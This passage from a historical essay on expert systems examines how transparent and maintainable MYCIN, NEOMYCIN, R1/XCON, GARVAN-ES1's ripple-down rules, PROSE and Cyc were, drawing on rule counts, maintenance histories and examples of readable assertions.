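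Some of the words were misleading too. Rule 86 applied when an organism's need for oxygen was "not known". This meant that the engine had tried all the ordinary rules about oxygen and none had reached a conclusion, but a reader might think it meant that the doctor did not know. The term "significant" had come to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination, as different rule authors used it for whatever they needed to influence. Clancey found that the knowledge base did not include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium, although the program could generate long discussions of *E. coli*.

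Clancey at first labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", a wishful name in McDermott's sense. In 1993 he wrote that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

### Traces and reasons

Many designers of expert systems at the time chose production rules because they thought rules made a program clear and let people change one part without disturbing the others. Rules also seemed to make answers easy to explain, since a program could retrace its steps and print the rules. Van Melle called a rule "a coherent chunk of knowledge" and so a convenient unit of explanation. Scott and colleagues wrote that an explanation could consist simply of printing each rule, provided that the rules adequately showed why the program had acted. Clancey, one of the co-authors, spent much of the following decade studying that condition.

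In MYCIN, WHY meant "which rule needs this fact, and what is that rule trying to establish?" Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, pointed out in 1976 that the program lacked the knowledge to answer other meanings of the question. A doctor might also want to know why the rule was true, or why MYCIN was asking this now and not later.

A trace lists the steps a program took to reach its answer, but it doesn't give a reason to think those steps were good. The trace of a tetracycline decision is complete when it contains the child's age and the rule, even if the rule is wrong. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Research later discredited this explanation, though it remained a useful memory aid. A program could have used this rule about glucose correctly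 without containing any explanation for it, true or false.

A trace is still very useful because it lets a doctor find the rule that produced a bad recommendation and take it to someone who can judge it. The claim that rule-based systems explained themselves was true only in this sense.

### Putting the reasons back

Clancey's answer was NEOMYCIN, which he and Reed Letsinger described in 1981. They reorganised MYCIN's rules to separate the medical facts from the strategy for using them. NEOMYCIN arranged diseases in a hierarchy and labelled the links, so it could look up, for instance, the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. Its strategy consisted of meta-rules, which are rules about what to do next. One meta-rule was to pursue a disease's unusual causes, if it had any. The meta-rule for common causes came before it, and NEOMYCIN recorded that this order was deliberate.

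This made it possible to explain the strategy in general terms, and it put the questions in an order closer to a physician's. Before NEOMYCIN asked about a low white blood cell count, for example, it asked more broadly whether something had weakened the patient's defences. But the rebuilding took many hours with the people who had originally written the rules, who had to help work out what each condition was for. Some meta-rules were in an arbitrary order, and others followed a strategy that NEOMYCIN did not state. It still did not reason from the underlying medicine.

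Clancey tried to supply some of the medical reasoning with a separate program that explained 40 rules about bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholics, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more prone to infection. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and travels through the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

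Clancey left these steps out of the rules because, he argued, doctors mostly cannot observe them. Doctors infer how an organism got in after they have made the diagnosis, and a student who reasoned through the whole mechanism every time would be slow. Clancey concluded that a program needs both the quick rules and the reasons for them, even though the two partly repeat each other. But nothing forces them to agree, so someone could change a rule and leave the old justification beside it.

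William Swartout at MIT avoided that problem in XPLAIN (1983), which dealt with the heart drug digitalis. He wrote down medical facts about the drug and general principles for giving it safely, and an automatic programmer derived the advice program from them and recorded how it had done so. When the program asked for a patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could use the record to explain the question with the same facts and principles that had produced it. High calcium and digitalis can both push the heart towards a dangerous rhythm, so a patient with high calcium needs less of the drug. XPLAIN still couldn't justify the facts and principles themselves, and covering all of MYCIN's subject this way would have meant writing down far more medicine than MYCIN's rules contained.

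Making reasons explicit also had a drawback that Clancey noticed only later. NEOMYCIN had a meta-rule to ask general questions before specific ones, which is good advice when the doctor is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. If someone replaces the meta-rule with those reasons, the program must find out whether both conditions hold, and it may fail to apply the advice in cases where it would have helped. By 1993 Clancey no longer thought that a program could be a "glass box" by itself. He thought its transparency depended on how its design fitted the practices of the people who used it, which is close to what Rosenberg had argued about airline clerks and analysts.

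### How transparent was it?

MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. At that size, a person could read it one rule at a time, and most rules were short enough for a doctor to dispute. But a reader could not tell from a rule why each condition was there or what the number at the end meant.

People who had never seen MYCIN's code could trace its reasoning, and more thoroughly than SHRDLU's. This was partly because MYCIN was simple. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, called it shallow because most of its chains of reasoning were short and it had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatment cures them. A deeper program would have explained its answers with better reasons, but its traces would have been longer.

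MYCIN was only partly predictable. It considered all the rules that bore on a goal, and Shortliffe wrote that their order did not affect its advice, so it avoided the uncertainty in the bank's four rules. But its experts seem to have learned what their rules did together by watching them run. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits much of the early success to Shortliffe's ability to quickly show Cohen and Axline, on a working prototype, the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting. With 500 rules, there were 124,750 pairs that might interact.

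The group evaluated MYCIN's performance, and Clancey reported that it was good, but there was no mathematical proof that its advice would be correct. An organism has only one true identity, and Shortliffe wrote that the certainty factors supporting rival values of such a quantity could be shown never to add up to more than 1. But Scott and colleagues print MYCIN's list for one organism, with *E. coli* at .74, *Bacteroides* at .7 and six others below them, and the eight figures add up to 2.51. The program may have changed between the two accounts, or the doctors' rules may not have met the proof's assumptions.

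## R1/XCON: a rule base half of which changed every year

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a rule-based program called R1 to check customers' orders and plan how to assemble them. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started work on it in December 1978, and DEC later renamed it XCON. (A different McDermott proposed replacing a program's names with meaningless symbols.) R1 began with about half as many rules as MYCIN and grew to more than twelve times MYCIN's size. DEC's factories relied on R1 as it grew, so the engineers who maintained it had to understand it well enough to change it without breaking it.

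### Configuring a VAX

Most computer makers sold a few standard systems. DEC let customers choose from a long list of options, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind, as McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years*, a 1981 article about R1's development. Somebody had to plan each one separately. DEC then supported about 420 components for its VAX-11/780 computer, according to McDermott's *R1* (1980). A person planning a system needed around eight facts about each component, such as its voltage and power draw, or more than 3,300 facts in total. A typical order contained about 90 components.

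R1 took an order, added any essential parts the customer had left out, decided where everything should go, and drew diagrams for the technician who would assemble the machine. The constraints were fiddly. For example, the circuit boards that control disks and terminals slot into frames called backplanes, and a box holds five backplanes of four slots each. A nine-slot backplane can replace two of these, but not the second and third, because all the boards in a backplane must draw power from the same regulator, and one regulator powers the first two positions while another powers the rest.

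DEC had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for this job. Much of the knowledge was not written down, and the experts had never thought about how many constraints they followed. McDermott eventually extracted 480 rules from them.

### How OPS picks a rule

McDermott wrote R1 in OPS4, a language for production rules that researchers at Carnegie Mellon had developed. An OPS program keeps its rules in one store and the facts about the current job in another, called working memory. For R1, those facts described the components on the order, the parts of the plan it had completed so far, and the results of any calculations. The inference engine repeated three steps, known together as the recognise-act cycle:

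1. Match: find every rule whose conditions fit the facts in working memory.
2. Choose: pick one of the matching rules.
3. Fire: carry out that rule's actions, which usually add, change or delete facts.

It stopped when no rule matched, or when a rule's action was to stop.

Unlike MYCIN, which worked backwards from a goal, R1 worked forwards from the customer's order, and one rule's action could remove a fact that another rule needed. The choice of which rule to fire could therefore matter a great deal, though often it didn't. If two identical drives were waiting for a place, for example, either could go first. Where the choice did matter, R1 relied heavily on what McDermott called the special-case strategy. If one rule matched all the facts that another matched, and some more, OPS fired the first, on the assumption that somebody had written it for that particular situation.

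Here is a small invented program that uses the same strategy. A customer has ordered a disk drive, a backup battery and a cabinet with one free slot. The program starts with two rules.

- PLACE DRIVE: if a drive has no place and a slot is free, put the drive in the slot.
- ADD CABINET: if a drive has no place and no slot is free, add a cabinet with four free slots to the order.

The PLACE DRIVE rule fires, the drive goes into the slot, and no other rule matches. The technician finds that the plan leaves out the battery. A programmer learns that batteries go in before drives and adds a rule.

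- PLACE BATTERY: if a drive has no place, a battery has no place and a slot is free, put the battery in the slot.

This rule matches everything PLACE DRIVE matches, plus the battery, so OPS fires it first. The slot is now full, so PLACE DRIVE no longer matches and ADD CABINET does. ADD CABINET adds a cabinet to the order, and PLACE DRIVE then puts the drive there. The programmer changed neither of the old rules and wrote nothing about cabinets.

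The customer may really need the second cabinet. But if batteries can also stand on the cabinet floor, the programmer can write a more specific rule.

- BATTERY ON FLOOR: if a drive has no place, a battery has no place, a slot is free and the cabinet floor is free, put the battery on the floor.

| Rules in the program | Rules that fire, in order |
|---|---|
| PLACE DRIVE, ADD CABINET | PLACE DRIVE |
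| The same, with PLACE BATTERY | PLACE BATTERY, ADD CABINET, PLACE DRIVE |
| The same, with BATTERY ON FLOOR | BATTERY ON FLOOR, PLACE DRIVE |

Unlike the bank's four rules, these four have a definite outcome, which anyone can work out if they know the strategy and can see all four rules. But nobody can tell from PLACE DRIVE alone when it will fire, because that depends on which more specific rules exist.

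One of R1's general rules put an available power supply in the cabinet for a module "of any type" that needed one. A more specific rule for the unibus adaptor, which connects slower devices to the processor, put in a particular regulator along with the power supply. When both rules matched, only the specific one fired, so a reader who took "of any type" literally would be wrong about unibus adaptors.

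McDermott limited such surprises by dividing the job into 84 stages, which he called contexts. Each had about eight rules, and a rule could fire only in its own context. Each context also had a rule that closed it. The closing rule's only conditions were about the context itself, so the special-case strategy left it until no other rule in the context matched. McDermott pointed out that the context names were bare symbols in R1, with no description attached.

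With this arrangement, a person could study R1 a few rules at a time. In a shorter conference paper, also from 1980 and titled *R1*, McDermott calculated that on average three rules could fire immediately before any given rule, and three immediately after it. He left out the 106 rules that only produced the output, which left 666. Those rules form 221,445 pairs but have only about 2,000 possible steps from one rule to the next, so fewer than one pair in a hundred could fire back to back.

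Rules could still affect each other indirectly, as when one rule placed a board in space that a later rule needed. McDermott tried to order the stages so that no decision upset an earlier one, and mostly succeeded. The exception was fitting boards into boxes, where R1 sometimes tried a whole arrangement that did not fit and had to start again with less strict requirements for the order of the boards.

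### Learning from mistakes

McDermott demonstrated the first version in April 1979. It had about 250 rules and could plan simple orders, and he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. For the next five months he showed its plans to DEC's experts. Whenever an expert spotted a mistake, he found the rule responsible, asked what was wrong with its conditions, and either changed it or split it into two rules that distinguished the cases. Traceability was useful here because he could trace a mistake in a diagram to one short rule that the expert could criticise. By September there were about 750 rules, and McDermott was surprised that the special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

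That autumn, six experts checked R1's plans for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order and about an hour on each of the last 48. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned finer details than human planners usually worked out. DEC began using R1 regularly in January 1980.

Many people at DEC expected R1 to get at least 90 percent of orders right soon. But between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly among wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input, and confusion by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules therefore accounted for about two in five reports, affecting roughly one order in six. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had met only a tiny fraction of the possible orders by the end of the test. Anyone could inspect the rules throughout this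 period, but the missing ones came to light when an unfamiliar order arrived.

In the April 1980 report, McDermott wrote that refining and extending the knowledge of a program like R1 was "quite easy". By the following year he had qualified this, writing that adding knowledge bit by bit was likely to make a rule base "convoluted" and so less intelligible to the people who maintained it. He had learned this by rewriting R1 in OPS5, a newer version of its language, in early 1980. The rewrite took him and three colleagues about four person-months and reduced R1 to about 500 rules, although the new version could do slightly more than the old one. They removed about 100 rules that tested whether a goal had been reached and another 50 that a feature of OPS5 made unnecessary, and added about 50. The remaining reduction of about 150 rules came from removing duplicates, replacing groups of rules with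 one general rule, and simplifying R1's strategies.

So about a fifth of the old rules existed only because knowledge had arrived piecemeal. McDermott suspected that one rewrite would not be enough, but he did not think better planning could have avoided the mess, because the experts seemed able to supply their knowledge only when they saw what the program got wrong. He had accidentally tested this on two subtasks. The experts had sworn that they had told him everything about them, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures instead of rules. The experts were mistaken, and the rewrite turned the procedures into rules.

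### Thousands of rules

R1 grew back quickly. Factories complained that R1 always added the missing parts to an incomplete order, while they would assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest. McDermott and two DEC engineers made R1 plan such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without, which took about 50 rules. Planning to suit particular customers took about 100 more, laying out the machines on the customer's floor took another 100, and the problem reports led to about 100 more. These additions required almost no changes to the existing rules, which is good evidence for the usual claim that rules let a program grow a little at a time.

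DEC then took over maintenance. McDermott reported that the engineers took about three months each to become proficient in OPS5, after which they could make appropriate changes whenever R1 turned out to lack something. Some of them had almost no programming experience. In *R1 and Beyond*, Stephen Polit of DEC described a harder handover, in which the maintenance group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. He also thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

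*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. The system performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of University of Auckland course notes, puts the count at 10,129 rules in September 1988.

| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
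|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

The last two counts were made so close together that they may not cover quite the same set of rules. By some estimates, the total never went much above 6,000.

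If half of the 6,200 rules changed in a year, DEC's engineers altered about 3,100, or around a dozen every working day. Even an engineer who had learned the whole rule base in January would have been out of date on much of it by December.

### One rule and nineteen million pairs

The Auckland notes reprint one XCON rule in English, with comments, from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a 1989 article by Barker and O'Connor, who worked on DEC's expert systems. The rule, which puts a certain type of disk drive in the top of a disk cabinet, has 14 conditions and five actions. In 1980, R1's configuration rules averaged fewer than eight conditions and four actions. One example is weak evidence of the average in 1988, but it shows what a maintainer might have to read.

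Each condition is a plain statement. The rule requires, for instance, that no disk attached to a certain connection (the idc bus) still has to be placed, and that every disk space in the unibus cabinets is full. According to the comments, the first condition is there so that those disks go in first, and the second so that R1 fills the unibus cabinets before it uses a separate disk cabinet. Both control the order of the work, like the age condition in MYCIN's rule about alcoholics, though a reader might take them for facts about how the hardware works. The rule also puts the disk at the top, but only the comments give the reason, which is that someone has to be able to change the removable disk inside it.

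The rule is still readable with its comments beside it, although it takes a while. To find out whether a change to it is safe, a maintainer has to consider the other rules too. XCON's 6,200 rules form 6,200 × 6,199 / 2 = 19,216,900 pairs, which is an upper bound on the number a maintainer might have to check. Far fewer pairs must have actually interacted. If XCON had kept to about eight rules per context, as R1 did in 1980, it would have had about 775 contexts with 28 pairs in each, or 21,700 pairs in all. That lower figure leaves out effects between contexts, such as one rule using up space that another needs.

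A maintainer who could be sure of the lower figure would have had a large but feasible job. Being sure was difficult because OPS itself did not organise the rules. It tested all of them on every cycle, and the contexts were a convention that McDermott had built out of ordinary conditions.

Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, called the maintenance of XCON a nightmare. They thought large rule bases were hard to understand and change in large part because the rules did not include their purpose. For example, a rule that adds a regulator to the order contains its conditions and action, but a reader has to infer that its purpose is to prepare the way for another rule. Clancey made nearly the same complaint about MYCIN, though he wanted to use the rules to teach students, whereas DEC needed them to ship computers.

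### RIME and its alternatives

DEC's remedy was RIME, a new rule language whose name stood for "R1's implicit made explicit". People reading XCON had to work out a rule's purpose from its conditions, but RIME required the programmer to declare which part of the problem a rule belonged to and what role it played there, for example whether it proposed a next step, helped to choose between proposed steps, or carried one out. DEC's engineers also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, a 1993 AT&T paper by Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, says they did this partly because DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain.

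RIME therefore made it easier for several people to understand the program between them, but it did not bring back the situation of 1979, when McDermott had written nearly all the rules himself.

It is hard to say how well RIME worked. When Soloway and colleagues assessed it, engineers were still using it to write XCON's successor, so the assessment could only judge whether the new system was likely to be easier to maintain. Bachant, one of the assessors, had also worked on RIME. XCON remained valuable to DEC in the meantime. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of lecture notes, credits it with 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent and savings of 25 million dollars a year, but also mentions that DEC had to do expensive rewriting to restore the system. The Auckland notes put the savings at about 40 million dollars a year, according to DEC itself.

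Yen and colleagues proposed a different way to state what a rule is for. In their system, CLASP, a rule's action only names an operation, and separate methods describe how to perform it in various situations. The programmer also specifies how the system should choose among the methods. In their example, an operation displays the status of a car. If one method warns about low tyre pressure and another about low brake fluid, the driver should see both warnings, so the programmer specifies that all applicable methods should run. For other operations, the programmer can specify that only the most specific method should run, as the special-case strategy did throughout R1. A maintainer can look up the policy for each operation and doesn't have to remember how the engine settles conflicts in general.

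Others gave up on ordinary production rules for configuration. In 1988, Neumann's *Configuration Expert Systems* compared XCON with three other configuration programs and concluded that the task needed an architecture very different from the usual rules. PROSE, an AT&T program that Wright and colleagues describe, later used such an architecture to plan telephone switching equipment. Its knowledge base consisted mainly of descriptions of what a valid product looks like. For example, one type of shelf had seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, so a formula limited the number of packs of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. If an order listed six of one and two of the other, PROSE found a contradiction.

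That formula doesn't depend on when anything happens. PROSE could use it to build a plan or to check one a customer had drawn up by hand. R1's PLACE rules, both invented and real, describe what to do at a certain moment, and a person has to work out what final arrangements they allow. Wright and colleagues reported that product experts could read PROSE's descriptions with a little help and often corrected them during code inspections. C-Classic, the language the descriptions were written in, also checked them against each other and flagged many inconsistencies before anyone ran the program.

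To keep the checking fast enough to be practical, C-Classic's designers left out any general way to write "or" or "not". PROSE's descriptions also could not cover everything, so its builders still needed some rules. Wright and colleagues were reporting on their own program and did not measure it against XCON, so their remark that maintenance was "clean and straightforward" is encouraging but weak evidence.

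Automatic checks like these can also find certain faults in ordinary rules. A checking program could search the invented cabinet rules for duplicates, rules that can never fire, circles like the one MYCIN's engine skipped, and situations that no rule covers. If ADD CABINET were missing, for example, the program could report that nothing happens when a drive has no place and the cabinet is full. It could also report that PLACE BATTERY is a special case of PLACE DRIVE and will always fire first. It can't determine whether batteries belong in slots, which someone would have to learn from an engineer or from a technician's complaint.

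### Trouble in smaller rule bases

McDermott found R1 convoluted when it had about 750 rules and covered a single model of computer, so XCON's later size of six thousand rules doesn't fully explain the problem. The US Federal Highway Administration had a similar problem with a smaller program that advised on expert systems. The agency's *MVP-CA Methodology for the Expert System Advocate's Advisor (ESAA)* (1997) calls the program "relatively small, but ill-structured" and describes a tool that grouped its rules in several ways to show what they had in common.

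A medical example shows how a small rule base can get into this state without new products to handle. GARVAN-ES1, a program at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, added short comments to thyroid hormone test results to help the doctors who had ordered the tests interpret them. When it went into routine use in the mid-1980s, experts agreed with about 96 percent of its comments. Paul Compton and his colleagues spent the next four years correcting it whenever an expert objected. Agreement rose to 99.7 percent, and the rule base roughly doubled.

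The last few percent took about as many rules as everything before them, and R1 had followed a similar course in 1979. The rules in GARVAN-ES1 also grew longer, because the team kept adding conditions to stop them from firing on the wrong patients. After a few years, it could be difficult to find the original medical point in a rule. Unlike the computers that R1 configured, the thyroid gland doesn't change every year, although laboratories do change their tests.

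Compton concluded that experts who correct a program are explaining why one conclusion is better than another for the case in front of them, not really passing on their knowledge. The explanation changes with the case. He and his colleagues based a method called ripple-down rules on this idea.

Suppose a program has the rule "if the hormone TSH is high, report an underactive thyroid". (TSH stimulates the thyroid, and the body releases more of it when the thyroid produces too little hormone.) An expert rejects this report for a patient who already takes thyroid hormone tablets. In R1 or GARVAN-ES1, a programmer would edit the rule, or write another one and check that it did not conflict with the rest. With ripple-down rules, the expert attaches an exception to the rule that produced the rejected report: "unless the patient takes thyroid hormone, in which case report that the dose may be too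 low". The engine considers the exception only after that rule has matched, so the exception does not affect patients with normal TSH or any other part of the program.

The program also stores the patient case that led to each rule. When the expert writes an exception, the program lists the differences between the new patient and the stored one, and the expert has to include at least one of them as a condition. In the example, the stored patient took no tablets, so that patient's report stays the same. Other patients whom the old rule handled correctly could now get a wrong report. But an expert with no programming skills can make a change and know in advance which part of the program it can affect.

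The method made the effects of a change more predictable, but it did so by making the rules harder to understand on their own. "If the patient takes thyroid hormone, report that the dose may be too low" is bad advice for most people who take the tablets, and makes sense only below the rule about high TSH. A rule ten levels down makes sense only with the ten above it. A correction in one branch does not affect the others, so experts may have to enter the same medical knowledge several times. A reader has to search the whole tree to find everything the program contains about thyroid tablets.

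Unmodified ripple-down rules would not have suited XCON. GARVAN-ES1 took a finished set of test results and produced a comment, so a wrong comment affected nothing else. XCON built its plan in about a thousand steps, and a new exception at one step would have changed the facts that later steps used.

### The part played by DEC's products

DEC kept releasing new computers and parts, and no program can find a place for a disk drive that nobody has described to it. Frequent revision doesn't make something opaque, since a railway timetable is rewritten every year and remains readable. On this view, the 50 percent annual change mostly reflects the computer business in the 1980s and is very weak evidence about production rules.

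This is partly true. PROSE had a very different design from XCON, but Wright and colleagues found that some AT&T products changed almost as quickly as DEC's, at 40 to 50 percent a year. They complained that the knowledge engineers had no control over the timing, since the configurator had to be ready whenever the product was. Changes can come from outside in other fields too. In *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) wrote that legislatures amend and repeal the law at irregular and unpredictable intervals, and that this had limited the practical use of programs containing legal rules.

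A rate of change in products isn't the same as a rate of change in rules. Soloway and colleagues counted rules, while the figure that Wright and colleagues give for DEC refers to product knowledge. One new cabinet might require changing one rule in a tidy program but ten in an untidy one. The 1980 rewrite had revealed many cases where one general rule could replace several, and such redundancy was probably hard to avoid in a program that grew from 500 rules to 6,200 in seven years. So some of the yearly change may have come from how people had written the rules.

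The growth of the product line also can't explain why each change became harder to make. If the rules had been as easy to understand in 1987 as in 1981, more products would have meant more work of the same kind, and DEC could have hired more maintainers. Instead, it designed a new language because it wanted programmers to be able to declare the purpose of a rule. That feature seems to be a better guide to what its engineers found difficult. To tell how much of the burden came from new products and how much from rules that were hard to understand, one would need to know how many hours an average change took in 1981 and in 1987, and how many rules it affected.

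## Cyc: thirty million readable assertions

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984, and his company, Cycorp, was still extending it when he died in 2023. By then it held around 30 million assertions, nearly five thousand times the number of rules XCON had in 1987. Unlike an XCON rule, a typical Cyc assertion states something about the world, such as that dogs are mammals, so a reader can understand it without working out when the program will use it. Cyc should therefore be a good test of whether size alone can make a system of clear parts hard to understand.

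### Writing down what everyone knows

Lenat had written two earlier programs, AM and EURISKO, that searched for interesting mathematical ideas and useful rules of thumb. Liu, in an April 2025 history of Cyc subtitled *Obituary for the greatest monument to logical AGI*, describes how both made promising discoveries and then stopped producing them. Lenat concluded that a program needs a large stock of ordinary knowledge before it can learn much by itself. Expert systems also lacked this knowledge. One might diagnose a rusty car with measles because the user had reported reddish spots and no rule specified what sort of thing can catch measles.

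In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) described his plan as priming a pump. People would write about a million axioms (assertions entered by hand rather than inferred by the program), and from the mid-1990s the program would know enough to learn the rest from text. Lenat recalled that he and Mary Shepherd started "knowing we had little chance of success" but seeing no alternative. Examples of what they wrote down include that nobody eats while asleep, that other people's noses are normally visible but their hearts are not, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

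The team first meant to encode encyclopedia articles, 400 of them and then 30,000, but turned instead to what the articles left out because writers can assume that readers already know it. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Everyone understands that the horse's head is wet, and if "roof" replaced "head", everyone would understand that the barn's roof was wet. Cycorp's ontologists, the people who entered knowledge, wrote down what a reader must know to get this right, which is that horses have heads, barns have roofs, and barns don't have heads. Then they looked for the most general version that was still usually true, perhaps that animals have heads, and added points that nobody would think to mention, such as that two horses don't share a head.

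### What an assertion looks like

By the late 1980s the ontologists were writing in CycL, a formal language based on logic. These examples come from Liu's history.

| CycL | English |
|---|---|
| `(#$genls #$Dog #$Mammal)` | Every dog is a mammal. |
| `(#$isa #$Socrates #$Human)` | Socrates is a human. |
| `(#$implies (#$isa ?X #$Human) (#$Mortal ?X))` | If something is a human, it is mortal. |

The mark `#$` introduces a term from Cyc's vocabulary, and a question mark introduces a variable, which can stand for anything. Many terms came with a note in English. According to the note for `#$Philosopher`, a philosopher is someone who habitually thinks about philosophical matters, and most philosophers today are academics or professionals.

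Everyday sentences are harder to read in this form. Cyc represents "John gave Mary a book" as an event with its own name, say Event123. Separate assertions record that Event123 is an event, that its sender was John, that its receiver was Mary and that the object was a certain book. This lets the ontologist add any number of further details, such as "last August" or "in the library", which would not fit in a single "give" relation with places only for the giver, the receiver and the gift. But somebody who comes across just one of these assertions might learn only that John was the sender in Event123.

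A reader also has to know the order of each relation's arguments. In the logical notation that Lenat and Marcus use to explain Cyc's reasoning, `parent(x, y)` means that x is the parent of y, but `daughter(p, d)` means that d is the daughter of p. Anyone who reads the second in the same order as the first will mistake the parent for the daughter.

Even Cycorp's staff could briefly misread CycL. Lenat and Marcus report that GPT-3, an early large language model, was given an English question to translate into CycL, asking whether the listener had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain day. The result amazed the Cyc team, who at first thought it might be nearly right. When they looked more closely, they found that several relations had the wrong names or the wrong kinds of arguments, and that the date was in the listener's place as the thing touching the blue object.

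### How contradictory assertions live together

The assertion that you can usually see people's noses is false in a dark room. Lenat dealt with this by sorting Cyc's assertions into contexts, which Cycorp also calls microtheories, each with its own assumptions. That assertion belongs to a context where the people are awake, healthy and sighted, and there is enough light. In another context it is totally dark, and you can't see anything. The two assertions don't clash, because neither context includes the other. If Cyc uses an assertion from the first context in a third one, it has to bring along any assumptions that the third context doesn't share.

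Contexts also separate times, places, beliefs and fictions. Cyc can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context, and in its real-world context it can answer that there aren't any. A context can be a special case of broader ones, so the context for Canadian professional hockey falls under those for hockey, Canadian sports and professional sports, among others. Contexts keep the assertions short, since nobody has to start each one with "In the year 2023".

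To know what one of these short assertions commits Cyc to, a reader has to look up its context, that context's assumptions, and those of every broader context above it. Lenat mentioned hundreds of contexts in 1995. According to Lenat and Marcus, about 10,000 had names by 2023, though Liu gives a figure of over 20,000 for 2010, some of them 50 levels down. Liu also quotes Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who worked with a version of Cyc that the company released for research. They wrote that a trained ontologist could easily spend several minutes choosing the right context for a new assertion.

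Assertions in the same context can conflict too, because nearly all of them are true only by default. At first each assertion had a certainty factor, as MYCIN's rules did. Lenat abandoned this when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. A rule that one person had marked 0.7 would outrank a rule that another had marked 0.65, even if neither had thought about the other's rule. The ontologists instead wrote assertions of the form "A is less likely than B", which a reader can at least find and dispute.

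To answer a question, Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer and applies rules for preferring some arguments to others. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque (in reality, most speak Spanish). Cyc would prefer the argument that Fred speaks Basque, because it is more specific. R1 used the same special-case strategy to choose rules, but Cyc also keeps the losing argument and can show it to the user.

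### Forty-two years of reading

Cycorp never published a regular count of its assertions, so the history has to come from scattered remarks.

| Date | Approximate number of assertions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1 million | Liu |
| 1995 | 1 million, plus millions that Cyc had inferred | Lenat |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | Liu |
| 2019 | 24 million | calculated from figures in Liu |
| 2022 | 30 million | Liu |

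The 2019 figure comes from a talk in which Lenat said that the 120,000 assertions his team had written for one hospital were half a percent of the total.

Much of the difference between these numbers is real growth, but the 1989 and 1995 counts describe different collections, because the team rewrote Cyc around 1990 and re-entered its knowledge in the new language. The 1995 count also leaves out everything Cyc had worked out and stored. Lenat and Marcus describe the tens of millions of assertions in 2023 as hand-authored, but much of the later writing was for customers. A database about terrorism, for example, held over 200,000 assertions, many of them plain facts about particular people and groups.

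Lenat had good reason to call the exact number a red herring. To let Cyc infer that nothing is both a mouse and a moose, one could write a rule for each such pair. Lenat and Marcus estimated that this would take around a hundred million rules for the 10,000 most common types of living thing. Cyc's ontologists instead gave it the biologists' classification and one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one falls under the other. A system with more assertions may therefore just be using more of them to express the same knowledge.

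The labour figures are puzzling as well. The team once estimated that writing a rule took about 80 minutes, including working out what it should say and testing it. At that rate 30 million rules would take 20,000 person-years, but Lenat and Marcus put the whole effort at 2,000. That is an average of eight minutes per assertion, even if none of that time went into the program itself. They say that software tools sped up the work and that people checked every axiom by hand before it went in. Many of the later assertions must have been much quicker to write than the early ones, and people may have checked them much more quickly too.

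Reading all 30 million assertions once, at ten seconds each, would take about 83,000 hours, or about 42 years at 2,000 hours a year. At the same speed, MYCIN's 500 rules would take under an hour and a half, and XCON's 6,200 about 17 hours. Ten seconds is probably too short, since a reader has to check each assertion's context and the order of its terms.

The reader would also fall behind as Cyc grew. Liu estimates that the number of assertions doubled about every six years. At that rate, Cycorp would add more than 3.5 million in the following year, while the reader got through 720,000. Around 2001, Lenat hoped Cyc would reach 100 million assertions, at which point he thought it would know as much as a typical person. Reading that many would take about 140 years.

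Forty-two people could divide up Cyc and read all of it in a year, but each of them would know only about a fortieth of it. Unlike an encyclopedia article, which a reader can trust without reading the rest, an assertion that one person had read could still combine badly with one that another person had read. Lenat and Marcus report that Cycorp's experiments with larger teams generally lowered total output, partly because the work became less coherent.

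### From a question to an answer

Lenat and Marcus use the example of whether Austin is in the Milky Way. A person could answer this from five assertions: Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States, the United States is on Earth, Earth is in the solar system, and the solar system is in the Milky Way. A rule that whatever is in a place is also in any larger place around it connects them in four steps. The reasoning is easy to follow once somebody has picked out the five assertions, but a program that has to find them among millions will try many useless combinations first.

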